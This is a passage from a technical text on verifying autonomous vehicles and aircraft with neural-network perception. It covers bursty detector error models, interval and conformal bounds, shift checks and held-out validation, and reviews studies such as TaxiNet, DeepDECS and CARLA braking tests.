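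Several objects are harder. Suppose every pedestrian has a latent condition and the controller remembers whether it detected that pedestrian in the previous frame. For each value of the frame counter, the number of states is then:

| Pedestrians | One shared condition | A condition for each | A condition for each, counted by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| 5 | 64 | 1,024 | 56 |
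| 10 | 2,048 | 1,048,576 | 286 |

The choice between the first two arrangements should depend on what causes the outages, even though sharing a condition makes the model smaller. Suppose two pedestrians stand together and the car brakes once it has detected either of them in two consecutive frames. If each pedestrian has an independent latent condition, the car fails with probability 0.0396², or about 0.0016. If they share one, the probability is 0.030, nearly 19 times as high. A scene with both glare and parked vans needs a shared condition in addition to the individual ones, which doubles the values in the third column of the table.

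The last column comes from merging equivalent states, which doesn't change the answer to the query. Two states are equivalent if they have the same labels and the same total probability of moving into each group of equivalent states. An algorithm can find the groups by sorting the states by label, then splitting any group whose members differ in these probabilities until no more splits are needed. If all the pedestrians have the same parameters and the property doesn't depend on which pedestrian is which, it is enough to count how many are in each of the four combinations of condition and previous output.

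In the listing, the 18 reachable states in which the car brakes are equivalent, and so are the four in which it is late. Merging these reduces 213 states to 193. The only equivalent pair in the 39-state chain is the two states with one frame left and a miss in the previous frame, because the car will then be late in either condition. States that differ only in the condition would also be equivalent if both conditions had the same miss rate from that distance to the end of the run.

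The other remedy is symbolic storage. The program encodes the variables in binary and stores the transition matrix as a decision diagram, a graph in which identical parts appear only once. Product models repeat the same four numbers in T for every plant state and every pedestrian, so the diagram can be far smaller than a list of every transition. Transition probabilities that vary with distance reduce this repetition. The computed probabilities may still take a lot of memory to store, since nearly every state has a different one. Hensel and colleagues made Storm's solvers and symbolic engines easy to exchange, so an engineer can try more than one on the same model.

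### Three studies without a latent condition

The product model extends earlier work in which the detector has a single table. The TaxiNet study by Păsăreanu and colleagues includes a complete PRISM listing. The aircraft's position across the taxiway has five classes and its heading has three. In each time step, the model draws the estimated position and heading from their tables, chooses to go straight, left or right, and moves the aircraft. A program counter orders these actions, as the variable t does for the car. One query computes the probability of leaving the taxiway, and the other computes the probability of turning more than 35 degrees.

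Adding a latent condition would require one new variable, the commands that move it, and a second copy of the eight perception commands (one for each row of the two tables). The controller and the aircraft's dynamics would stay the same. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds for a query over 30 steps, so the larger model should still be quick to check. The study mentions that it simplifies by drawing the position and heading errors independently. A latent condition that affects both would correct this by making the errors tend to occur together.

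The study's second model adds a run-time guard that checks the network's internal values for patterns associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after M failures in a row it hands over control, for instance to the pilot. In the test set 82.1% of images passed, and the model applies this rate independently to every new image. With M = 3, the probability of a handover in a given step is 0.179³, or about 0.006. But the repeated images come in quick succession, probably in the same light. If whatever caused the first failure always persisted through the next two images, the probability would be 0.179, about 31 times as high. Păsăreanu and colleagues took the low probability of handovers as a sign that the guard works well. That probability depends heavily on the independence assumption, so the model needs a separate pass rate for each condition.

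In the conference version of their study, Păsăreanu and colleagues explain that the horizon is short because the controller only steers between waypoints that another part of the system sets. With a latent condition, each stretch between waypoints must start with the right probability of an outage, because an outage from the previous stretch may still be going on. For the same reason, raising the success probability of one stretch to the n-th power doesn't give the success probability of n stretches. Păsăreanu and colleagues also call their analysis average-case rather than worst-case. A latent condition splits such an average into separate risks for runs that begin in an outage and runs that don't.

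Badithela and colleagues studied a car that must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is there, and otherwise must not. They filled their distance-based tables by running YOLOv3, a widely used image detector, on 85 scenes from nuScenes. They then computed the probability that the car meets its requirements from the resulting Markov chain, and they name Storm as a suitable tool for this. The detector, which had been trained on a different data set, found only 31 of the 158 pedestrians within 10 metres, and the probability of meeting the requirements was around 20%. Using a separate table for each distance roughly doubled the probability at low speeds.

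With a latent condition, each distance range would have two matrices, and the chain's state would include the condition. Because the nuScenes frames come in sequence, the same data could be used to estimate the transition probabilities. Modeling bursts could make this car look either more or less safe. If the detector usually fails and the car needs several correct outputs, success may be more likely when correct outputs cluster.

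Badithela and colleagues use two kinds of matrix. The ordinary one counts objects, and the model multiplies the probabilities for different objects as if their errors were independent. The second counts frames according to which statements are true in them, such as "there is a pedestrian". If the detector overlooks a whole group in a frame, that counts as one error, so this matrix captures misses that several pedestrians share within a frame. It doesn't capture misses that persist into the next frame, so a model that uses it still needs a latent condition.

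*Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepDECS, a method that searches for controllers instead of only verifying a given one. DeepDECS starts from a Markov chain that assumes perfect perception and has unknown parameters for the controller's decisions. It then adds the detector's estimate to the state and multiplies the probability of each transition that updates the environment's true class k by the probability of the estimate given k. A turn variable sets the order in which the system, the environment and the controller move. Calinescu and colleagues prove that the controller's decision probabilities in the resulting chain don't depend on k, as in a controller whose guards don't use c.

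They considered a POMDP but chose the parametric chain because the model checkers of the time couldn't find policies for their combinations of constraints and competing objectives. The search instead tries many parameter values and verifies an ordinary Markov chain for each, as in the comparison of braking rules above. In their first application, a warehouse robot decides at each waypoint whether to go on or wait, and the probability that it completes its mission without a collision must be at least 0.75. They varied the waiting probabilities in steps of 0.1 and kept the controllers with the best trade-offs between safety and travel time. In simulated journeys of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints, results came closer to the model's predictions as the journeys got longer. This supports the construction but is probably weak evidence about bursts, since the robot seems to face a new situation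 at each waypoint.

Their second application is more exposed to bursts. A network classifies a driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive from eye movements, heart rate and data about the car, and the controller issues alerts over a 45-minute trip. If the network misclassifies a driver, perhaps because of glasses, it may do so for the whole trip. A latent condition would enter the model at the step that draws the network's estimate, which would use a separate set of probabilities for each condition.

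DeepDECS controllers also receive the results of checks that run on each input, such as whether the network's confidence is above a threshold. In the published model these results are memoryless. If failed checks cluster during outages, a run of them is evidence that the condition is bad, and a controller can use this evidence because it observes the check results. Modelling this would require a joint table of estimates and check results for each condition. The controller would also need to remember some past results, which would add parameters to the search.

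## Verification when the error model's probabilities are uncertain

The four constants at the top of the PRISM listing are estimates from a log, but the model checker treats them as exact. With 180 outages in a 20,000-frame log, the standard error of r is 0.0064, so two standard errors either way put r between 0.077 and 0.103. The chance that an outage lasts more than 50 frames is (1 − r)⁵⁰, which runs from about 0.4% to 1.8% over this range. An error of 14% in r roughly halves or doubles that chance. For outages of more than 100 frames, the highest estimate is 17 times the lowest, because the error in r compounds with each frame.

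Uncertainty of this size can make verification inconclusive. The scalar control loop with total outages is unstable at r = 0.09 and stable at r = 0.094. Both values lie well inside the range, so half an hour of driving isn't enough to determine whether that loop is stable.

### Intervals in place of probabilities

An interval model states only what the log supports. For the braking car, two standard errors either way (calculated as if the latent condition were visible) give:

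| Parameter | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| p, good turns bad | 0.010 | 0.0085 to 0.0115 |
| r, bad turns good | 0.090 | 0.077 to 0.103 |
| Miss rate, good condition | 0.020 | 0.018 to 0.022 |
| Miss rate, bad condition | 0.820 | 0.803 to 0.837 |

In PRISM the intervals take the place of the numbers:

```
[condition] c=0 -> [0.9885,0.9915]:(c'=0) + [0.0085,0.0115]:(c'=1);
[condition] c=1 -> [0.077,0.103]:(c'=0) + [0.897,0.923]:(c'=1);
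```

The backward computation then needs one more operation at each step:

x(k, s) = max Σ P(s, s') · x(k−1, s'), over all probabilities P(s, s') that lie in their intervals and add up to 1.

The verifier finds this maximum by giving every next state the lower end of its interval, then assigning the remaining probability in order of risk, starting with the state most likely to lead to failure and filling each one up to its upper end. Suppose a frame can end in a miss (0.10 to 0.20), a misplaced detection (0.05 to 0.12) or a correct one (0.70 to 0.80), and the risks of failure from there are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01. The lower ends add up to 0.85. Of the remaining 0.15, 0.10 goes to the miss and 0.05 to the misplaced detection, so the worst-case risk is 0.20 × 0.3 + 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.077.

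For five misses in five frames, the interval model gives a probability between 0.017 and 0.039, compared with 0.0256 from the point estimates. If the requirement is a failure probability below 0.03, the point estimate meets it, but the interval extends both below and above 0.03, so the interval model can't settle whether the requirement holds. Lowering the upper end to 0.03 would take about seven times as much data, or roughly four hours of driving.

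Each of the four intervals has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that all four are right may be as low as about 80%. To be 95% sure of all four, we would have to widen each to 2.5 standard errors on either side of its estimate. The intervals are wider still because the condition is hidden.

### One unknown value or a new value in every frame

The interval for r can mean either that r is a single unknown number or that r may change from frame to frame within the interval. The model checker uses the second reading, because it takes the maximum separately for every state and step. The resulting bound is safe under either reading, but it can be too high if r is fixed.

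The two readings agree for the braking car because the highest p, the lowest r and the highest miss rates are always the worst choice, and a fixed set of parameters can have all of these values.

Fixing an unknown probability and letting it change in every frame give different bounds when the worst-case value varies from frame to frame. Suppose a car brakes on each detection and releases the brakes on each miss, and the car behind runs into it if the detector alternates between hit and miss for four frames. The detector's miss rate is constant but known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.7. With a fixed rate, the pattern hit, miss, hit, miss has probability at most 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. If the rate may change in every frame, the bound is 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, because the scheduler picks 0.3 for the hits and 0.7 for the misses. Free choice in every frame inflated the risk in the drizzle and broken sunlight example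 for the same reason.

If such a bound is too high to be useful, engineers can instead check an ordinary Markov chain at many fixed values in the range. The largest result may underestimate the worst case, so the values need to be closely spaced. But if weather or wear can make the parameter drift during a run, the frame-by-frame interpretation is the right one.

### Interval tables for a braking car

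Cleaveland and colleagues built interval models for the braking system introduced at the start. These models have no latent condition, but they account for two sources of error that a plain table leaves out. A detection rate computed from a finite number of frames is uncertain, and the true rate changes between the near and far edges of a distance bin.

Their method first divides the state space into bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of data points. The bins don't have to match the plant model's grid, because nondeterministic choices can cover the overlaps. For each bin, they compute the share of frames with a detection and a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate, based on the exact binomial distribution. If n of N frames have a detection and the confidence level is 1 − α, the lower end of the interval is the rate at which n or more detections would have probability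 α/2, and the upper end is the rate at which n or fewer would. For a bin with 100 misses in 1,000 frames, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 0.08 to 0.12.

The guarantee requires every bin's interval to be correct at once, so the total error probability α is split evenly across the |S| bins, giving each α/|S|. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval is wrong is then at most α, even if errors in different bins are correlated. With 20 bins and 95% confidence overall, the interval in the example widens to about 0.07 to 0.13.

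A Clopper–Pearson interval covers only the average detection rate in the bin. To cover the rate at every point, Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the whole data set and compute how much the fitted curve changes within the bin:

δ = (largest fitted rate in the bin) − (smallest fitted rate in the bin).

They then extend the interval by δ at both ends. Small bins therefore have a wide sampling margin, and large bins have a large δ. The detector in their synthetic test has a detection rate of 1/(1 + exp(0.1·(x − 35))) at a distance of x metres. If a log had 1,000 frames per metre, the margins for a single bin starting at 35 metres would be:

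| Bin width | Frames | Sampling margin | Enlargement δ | Total, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 100 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 0.10 |
| 1 m | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| 5 m | 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The enlarged intervals become the detector's part of an IMDP, and a nondeterministic plant model covers the grid. The theorem guarantees, with the chosen confidence, that the true probability of safety lies between the minimum and maximum that the model checker computes. This holds if the plant model includes every move the real car can make and the true detection rate varies by at most δ within each bin. The paper leaves a theoretical study of the second condition to future work. A detector that abruptly loses objects beyond some distance could violate it, because a logistic curve would smooth out the step.

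### The braking tests

The controller in the tests computes the time to collision and a warning index, which compares the remaining distance with the braking distance and a two-second driver reaction time. It brakes lightly if one of these falls below its threshold and fully if both do. It doesn't brake in frames without a detection, so this car, unlike the one in the running example, needs repeated detections to keep braking. Each test starts 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second.

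In the synthetic test, the detector is the weighted coin flip whose rate depends only on distance, so the true rates are known. The full method's range contained the simulated safety probability for every bin width. Without the enlargement, the range contained it only for very small bins. A table of plain point estimates did no better. It still gave a range, because the plant grid leaves choices open, but the range was narrower. Confidence intervals taken directly from the logistic regression matched the true rates almost exactly, as expected for a detector that follows a logistic curve. Cleaveland and colleagues also scaled δ by a factor between 0 and 1. At 0.7 the range still contained the true value, so the method has some slack.

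The second test used the widely used YOLO11 family of image networks in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. The team collected 181,000 labelled frames from 500 runs at a constant 6 metres per second. The braking controller then drove another 500 runs and crashed in 330, which puts the crash probability between 0.62 and 0.70 at 95% confidence. The full method's range contained the corresponding safety probability for every bin width. The range from point estimates never contained it, and the logistic regression's own intervals failed for small bins.

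Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain why the point estimates failed, since the log has more than 800 frames per metre. The different speeds in the two sets of runs or dependence between frames may have contributed, but the paper doesn't investigate this.

### Why these intervals don't cover bursts

The paper includes a noise term v(t) in its sensor equation but doesn't specify how v(t) relates to v(t − 1). Its proof implicitly assumes that the detector's noise is independent from frame to frame, because it assigns each plant state x a single detection probability and uses it for the next transition regardless of what happened before. The paper therefore uses the independent error model with intervals around its probabilities.

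The scheduler can choose any value in the interval in each frame, and its choice can depend on past frames. The guarantee therefore covers some dependence over time, as long as the probability of a miss given all past frames always stays inside the interval. The burst detector doesn't meet this condition. Its average miss rate is 0.10, but after three misses in a row the probability of another is 0.746.

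An interval of 0.08 to 0.12 around the average miss rate puts the probability of five misses in a row at no more than 0.12⁵, or about 0.000025. The burst model gives 0.0256, about a thousand times as much. More data widen the gap, because the interval shrinks towards 0.10 and the upper bound falls towards 0.00001.

One could widen the interval until it contains the miss rates of both conditions. The bound is then correct but nearly useless, because the scheduler can choose the outage rate in every frame of every approach:

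| Model | Probability of five misses |
|---|---|
| Interval of 0.08 to 0.12 around the average miss rate | 0.000003 to 0.000025 |
| Interval of 0.02 to 0.82, covering both conditions | 0.000000003 to 0.37 |
| Two latent conditions, with intervals for p, r and the miss rates | 0.017 to 0.039 |

The third model has the narrowest range that includes the true value of 0.0256. It keeps the latent condition as a state and uses intervals only for what the log leaves uncertain. The enlargement also applies to this model, with one δ for each condition.

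The sampling intervals are also too narrow, because the Clopper–Pearson formula assumes N independent trials with the same probability, but the 181,000 frames come from only 500 runs. Each run contributes about 362 frames, and eight or nine consecutive frames fall into the same 5-metre bin. With the braking detector's correlations, the interval for a bin should be about twice as wide as the formula gives. If the frames from one run always gave the same result, it would have to be nearly three times as wide.

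The braking tests don't expose either weakness. The synthetic detector has no bursts by construction. In CARLA, the car crashed in two-thirds of its runs, so a failure there doesn't require a rare streak. The paper also describes no changes in weather or lighting that could start an outage.

### Bright and dark stretches in any order

Intervals poorly describe a detector with two quite different error rates. Watson and colleagues instead keep a separate table for each known condition and leave only the order of the conditions unspecified. In the excerpt for a centred, straight aircraft, TaxiNet classified 964 bright-light images correctly and 44 as heading class 1. In the dark, it classified 499 correctly and 621 as heading class 1, so its most common answer was wrong.

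The separate tables give one Markov chain for bright light and one for darkness. A scenario is one of these chains run for a fixed number of steps, here 20. A matrix A and a column vector b summarize it. A(s, s') is the probability that an aircraft starting in state s is still on course and in state s' after 20 steps, and b(s) is the probability that it has failed by then. If the row vector x holds the probabilities of the starting states, x·b is the probability of failure during the scenario.

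Summaries combine by simple algebra. If one scenario follows another, the aircraft fails either in the first or, having survived that, in the second:

A = A₁·A₂,  b = b₁ + A₁·b₂.

Since x·b is linear in x, a linear program can find the worst starting distribution in a set. The "nominal" start in the table allows any distribution with at least 90% of its probability on a centred, straight aircraft, so up to 10% may be on the worst state. The other two starts instead require at least 90% near the centre and at least 90% on the far right, respectively.

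| Lighting in steps 1–20, then 21–40 | Nominal start | Near the centre | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled, redrawn at every step | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

From a nominal start, darkness is worse when it comes first than when it comes second, presumably because an aircraft that survives a dark stretch often ends up off-centre. The pooled figure doesn't show these differences. Watson and colleagues have no recorded or simulated taxi runs for comparison, so they can't tell which figure is closest to the real risk. They advise taking the high probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are coarse.

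The team also wanted a bound for any number of scenarios in any order. Checking every order is impractical, since ten scenarios with two kinds of lighting already have 1,024. Their rule looks for a condition φ on the starting distribution with two properties. If φ holds at the start of any scenario, the aircraft fails during that scenario with probability at most ε. If it survives, the distribution over its possible states satisfies φ again. The next scenario can then start from the same condition, whatever the lighting, and the probability of failure within k scenarios is at most

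1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

A small example has two states. From state 1 the system fails with probability 0.2 per scenario, stays with probability 0.6 and moves to state 2 with probability 0.2. From state 2 the figures are 0.1 for failure, 0.7 for staying and 0.2 for moving to state 1. Let φ say that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The worst start is then 0.7 in state 1, which fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. The surviving probabilities are 0.48 and 0.35, or 0.58 and 0.42 after division by their sum, so φ holds again. The same is true of every other start that φ allows, and the risk over k scenarios is at most 1 − 0.83ᵏ. (The paper gives 0.15 as the bound for one scenario, which this start exceeds.)

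To find φ, the team picks a value of ε, takes all starts that fail with probability at most ε in each scenario, and uses an automated solver to check whether the survivors always stay in this set. If they don't, the team raises ε. For TaxiNet with any mixture of bright and dark, the check succeeds at ε = 0.306, which bounds the failure probability at 0.52 for two scenarios and 0.84 for five. The two-scenario bound is below the 0.551 for two dark stretches because φ excludes some of the nominal starts. For bright light alone, the check succeeds at ε = 0.01, and the bound for ten scenarios is 0.096.

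The second case study is a simulated model race car with a laser scanner, and its scenarios are left turns, right turns and straight segments. With right turns and straights in any order, ε is 0.13, and adding left turns raises it to 0.74. The car's controller is given the type of segment it is on, but a controller can't be given the same information about glare.

The TaxiNet summaries take about 80 seconds to build and are built only once. After that, any sequence needs almost no further computation, whereas PRISM needed about 480 seconds for a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios.

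This approach captures long-lasting causes of error that a table averages out, and it needs no estimate of how often the lighting changes. But the bound covers the worst order of conditions, however unlikely. If we treat the braking car's latent condition in the same way, holding it fixed for all five frames, the failure probability is 0.37 in an outage and almost zero otherwise. Combining these two figures into 0.0256 requires p and r. The method also needs a label for each condition, and Watson and colleagues assume that the condition and the plant state together determine the distribution of the network's outputs. An unlabelled cause, such as a smear on the lens, would violate this assumption within a scenario.

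The tables give point estimates without intervals, even though splitting the images by lighting leaves fewer images for each row. The two methods could be combined. The summaries would also work for the burst model if each state includes the latent condition, so that an outage at the end of one scenario continues into the next.

### Conformal bounds on whole runs

Both methods so far assign probabilities to individual frames. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) instead calibrate on whole runs.

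Conformal prediction turns a set of measured errors into a bound for the next one. When N calibration scores are sorted from smallest to largest, the score at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ is at least as large as a new score with probability at least 1 − α. With 1,500 scores and α = 0.05, this is the 1,426th smallest. The method assumes only that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the old scores and the new one is equally likely. Consecutive frames of a video aren't exchangeable, but separate runs can be.

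Geng and colleagues consider perception that estimates a number, such as the car's position. They divide the state space into regions because the errors depend strongly on where the car is. For each region, a run's score is the largest error while the car was in that region. Each region i has an error bound that a new run exceeds with probability at most α_i, and the α_i add up to α. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − α, the error stays within the current region's bound throughout a new run.

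Since each run contributes one score per region, the errors within a run may be correlated in any way. A single bad frame and a burst of forty equally bad frames give the same score. A reachability analysis then computes every state the system could reach if the error took any value within its bound at each step. These possibilities include an error that stays at its limit for the whole run, so the guarantee covers bursts.

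The bound treats outages coarsely. Suppose a detector's position errors are small in the good condition and large in an outage. With the parameters of the braking example, 13.5% of five-frame runs contain at least one outage frame. At α = 0.05 the bound must therefore cover most of these runs, so the reachability analysis allows large errors in every frame. If only 3% of runs contained an outage, the bound could exclude all of them, and the guarantee would then not cover the runs that matter most.

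Calibrating each time step separately and combining the steps with a union bound is also valid when the steps are correlated, but it uses the data less efficiently than scoring whole runs. Over 90 steps, each step is allowed an error probability of 0.05/90, so a finite bound requires at least 1,799 calibration runs.

The team tested the method on two systems at 95% confidence, with 4,000 simulated runs each. In Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car must build momentum to climb a hill, a network estimates the position from deliberately blurred images. With seven regions, the computed sets of reachable positions had a total width of 4.36 over 90 steps, compared with 5.51 for the best bounds that vary with time instead of position. Of the 2,000 test runs, 95.2% stayed within the error bounds throughout. The computation took 256 hours instead of 48. On a model racing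 car with a laser scanner, the gain was much smaller, 2.456 square metres against 2.469, but the method could prove a distance of about 21 centimetres from the walls instead of 20.

A missed obstacle has no error size, so the method doesn't apply directly to the braking car. One could instead score each calibration run by its longest streak of misses, which would bound streak length without a model of how misses cluster. But to certify a failure probability of α, conformal prediction needs at least 1/α − 1 runs. That is about 39 runs for one failure in 39 approaches, and almost 100,000 for one in 100,000. A Markov model can be used to calculate the probability of rarer events from a smaller log, but it assumes a particular structure.

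The runs must also be exchangeable with future ones. Forty approaches recorded on the same sunny evening share the same glare, so they are not exchangeable with approaches flown in other light. Geng and colleagues collect their runs under the same controller that they verify, so a new controller would need new runs.

### Carrying a guarantee into a new environment

Every guarantee so far covers the conditions under which the data were collected. Peper and colleagues add a step that measures to what extent a verified model still applies under other conditions.

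They build an IMDP from Clopper–Pearson intervals for the probability of each possible position-estimate error in each plant state. A model checker then computes 1 − β, the lowest probability of safe behaviour over all schedulers and all values in the intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities with confidence 1 − α, then with that confidence the real system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. The confidence 1 − α reflects chance in the data collection, while the probability 1 − β reflects chance in a single run.

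As printed, their algorithm divides α by the number of error classes (11 for their hill-climbing car) but not by the number of plant states (1,073). The confidence that all the rows are right at once may therefore be less than 1 − α. Cleaveland and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing α by the number of bins.

For the new environment, the team collects a second data set and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the new error probabilities lie inside the old intervals. For each plant state, they start from a uniform prior over all possible sets of error probabilities and add the new counts, which gives a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution for probabilities that add up to 1. They draw many samples from it, and the share that falls inside the intervals is the confidence for that state, written 1 − γ.

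The result is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the new system fits the old model, and if it fits, it is safe with probability at least 1 − β. Wider intervals are more likely to contain the new system but allow worse behaviour, so engineers can raise the confidence by accepting a lower guaranteed probability of safety, or the reverse. The paper reports that the check reliably separated familiar environments from shifted ones in two case studies.

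A single confidence figure for the whole system requires combining the confidences of the individual states. Taking the lowest is the cautious choice, but a state with only a few new data points can bring it close to zero. Peper and colleagues prefer the median, which works well for detecting a shift. The median is a weak basis for a safety claim, because up to half of the states may fit worse than it indicates, and these could include the last few metres before an obstacle.

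Like any table of counts, the check also does not account for the order of the frames. Suppose the braking detector moves to a city where outages last 50% longer on average but are rarer, with r = 0.06 and p = 0.0067. The share of bad frames and the average miss rate are both still 10%. A new log of 10,000 frames has about 1,000 misses, and the check gives near certainty that the miss rate lies in the old interval of 0.08 to 0.12. Yet 4.5% of outages now last longer than 50 frames, compared with at most 1.8% under the old interval for r.

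The same Bayesian step would detect the change if it were applied to transitions between latent conditions. If the condition is visible and the data contain 60 exits from 1,000 bad frames, the probability that r lies between 0.077 and 0.103 is about 2%. When the condition is hidden, the posterior for r must be computed with the forward recursion over whole tracks, and reaching the same certainty would take more driving.

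## Testing the error model on held-out data and in closed-loop simulation

An error model should pass two checks in the city where it was fitted before it is tested in a new one. It should reproduce the detector's sequences of hits and misses on drives not used for fitting, and the product model should reproduce how often the whole system fails. A model that passes the first check can still fail the second, because the plant model may be wrong or the log may come from a different controller. Matching the failure rate alone is also weak evidence, since an error in the plant model can cancel one in the detector model.

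### Splitting the log by drive

Holding out a random 20% of the frames, as is usual, gives misleading results here because the frames recorded a tenth of a second before and after each test frame are in the training set.

Suppose a log has 20 drives, and low sun blinds the camera throughout two of them. The detector misses 82% of frames in those two drives and 2% in the others. A flexible model whose inputs include the street and the time of day can learn a separate miss rate for each drive. We score it by the average of −log(probability given to the actual result), which is lower for better forecasts:

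| Model and test | Score per frame |
|---|---|
| One fixed miss rate of 10% | 0.33 |
| Learned rate for each drive, tested on random frames from the same drives | 0.14 |
| Learned rate for each drive, tested on new drives | 0.52 |

The last row assumes that the street and time of day have no real connection with sun shining into the camera. On the frame split, the model scores far better than a fixed rate, but on new drives it scores much worse. Cutting each drive in half doesn't fix this, because the sun is the same in both halves. A random split also removes frames from the middle of outages, so the test set no longer contains intact runs of misses.

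Engineers should put each drive entirely in either the training set or the held-out set. With only a few drives, they can fit the model to all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for every drive. To support claims about new cities, they need to hold out whole cities.

In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021), Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate a lidar detector in CARLA. They used ten driving scenarios of about ten minutes each for training and an eleventh for testing. The detector found 61% of objects in the training scenarios and 48% in the test scenario. The network's figures were 64% and 53%, so it reproduced most of the drop but overestimated the detection rate in both. One test scenario is too few to tell how much this error varies from one drive to the next.

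### Five tests on held-out sequences

We keep the fitted parameters fixed and simulate perhaps a thousand artificial logs with the same track lengths as the held-out drives. If a statistic of the held-out log lies far outside its spread in the artificial logs, the model is wrong in that respect. The track lengths need to match because the end of a track cuts off runs of misses in both kinds of log.

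The table gives the expected values for the detector in the braking example and for two simpler models with the same miss rate. The tests become more demanding from top to bottom.

| Statistic | Two latent conditions (true) | One frame of memory | Independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Correlation between misses 1 frame apart | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0 |
| Correlation between misses 10 frames apart | 0.22 | 0.004 | 0 |
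| Runs of 5 or more misses in 20,000 frames | 130 | 112 | 0.2 |
| Runs of 10 or more misses in 20,000 frames | 30 | 10 | 0.000002 |
| Median longest run in a ten-minute drive | 18 | 13 | 3 |
| Log-likelihood gain over independence, per 1,000 frames | at least 119 | 101 | 0 |

All three models pass the test of the average miss rate. The histogram distance in the Volvo and Zenuity study has the same weakness.

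Comparing the autocorrelation of the model's errors with that of held-out errors immediately rules out a model that treats errors as independent. A model with one frame of memory matches the data at a lag of one frame and fails only at longer lags. Matching at every lag still isn't enough, because detectors with identical autocorrelations can differ more than twofold in their risk of five misses in a row.

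Run lengths are more directly related to the braking car's failures. The difference between 130 and 112 runs is not much larger than we would expect by chance in a log of this size, so the longer runs are more informative.

The longest run of misses in each drive tests the tail of the run-length distribution. Under the fitted model, about one ten-minute drive in twenty contains a run of 28 or more misses. If four of 20 held-out drives had one, that would be evidence against the model, because it would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Chance hits break up long outages, which makes the test less sensitive to them. For the mixture of short and long outages with the same mean, the median longest run is about 20, compared with 18 for the fitted model. The correlation at 50 frames separates the two models much better.

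Held-out likelihood uses the whole sequence. We run the forward recursion over each new drive with the parameters fixed and sum the log probabilities. The earlier five-frame track (hit, miss, miss, hit, miss) has probability 0.0020 under the two-condition model, 0.0008 under independence and 0.0004 under the model with one frame of memory. The model with one frame of memory does worst because it assigns a low probability to any miss that follows a hit. The two-condition model assigns the last miss a higher probability because the hit before it could be a chance detection during an outage.

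The comparison should use one likelihood difference per drive, because frames from the same drive aren't independent evidence. If the two models were equally good, the two-condition model would have the higher likelihood on at least 11 of 12 drives with probability 0.003, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for such a result.

Likelihood only ranks the candidate models, and the best of them may still be poor. Calibration provides an absolute check. The forward recursion forecasts the probability of a miss in each next frame, and the detector should miss 70% to 80% of the frames with a forecast between 0.7 and 0.8. But a calibrated model may still be no use for predicting streaks. The independent model is one example, and it is perfectly calibrated because it forecasts 10% in every frame and the detector misses 10% of frames.

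For the braking car, we can estimate the failure probability directly from the log. The car doesn't react until the first detection, so the controller has no influence on the five frames that determine whether it fails. The estimate is the fraction of windows of five consecutive frames in which the detector missed every time. A held-out log of 20,000 frames should contain about 511 such windows, or 2.56%. These windows overlap and come from only about 130 runs of misses, so the estimate has a relative standard error of at least 12%. For a controller that reacts earlier, this fraction no longer estimates the failure probability, and the test needs closed-loop simulation.

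### The real detector in a simulated loop

Piazzoni and colleagues consider a perception error model valid if and only if the vehicle behaves comparably with the model and with the actual perception system. They add that matching the size and distribution of the errors is easier but arguably less effective. This check also usually ignores the order of the frames.

A simulator that renders sensor data allows the full comparison. The engineer first drives the car in the simulator with the real detector, logs its hits and misses, and fits the error model to that log. The model checker then computes a failure probability for the controller, which the engineer compares with the failure rate in a new set of simulated runs with the real detector. The new runs need to include outages as often as the model assumes, because the braking car almost never fails if the condition is good in the first of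 the five frames. If 500 runs all started in clear conditions, they would probably show no failures even if the computed probability of 0.0256 were correct.

It also helps to repeat the runs with perfect perception, as Piazzoni and colleagues did 250 times for each scenario. Failures that still occur are caused by the controller or the scenario, so predicting them is not evidence that the error model is accurate.

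Sadeghi and colleagues could compare the detector and its imitation directly because their lidar data were synthetic, so both ran in the same simulator. In their first task, the car follows a fast vehicle that swerves aside and reveals a parked car. The car reached full braking after 13.5 seconds with both the real detector and the imitation. With perfect perception, it never braked harder than 9% of the maximum.

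Another model added random noise to positions and speeds but never missed an object. With this model, the car's path differed from its path with the real detector by 98% as much as it did under perfect perception, compared with 8% for the imitation. In this task, modeling noise without misses was little better than assuming perfect perception.

The second task was the CARLA leaderboard, a much longer and more varied set of urban and highway routes, with a stronger detector:

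| | Real detector | Imitation | Perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Median time between collisions, in seconds | 41 | 63 | 471 |
| Average share of the route completed | 82% | 94% | 91% |

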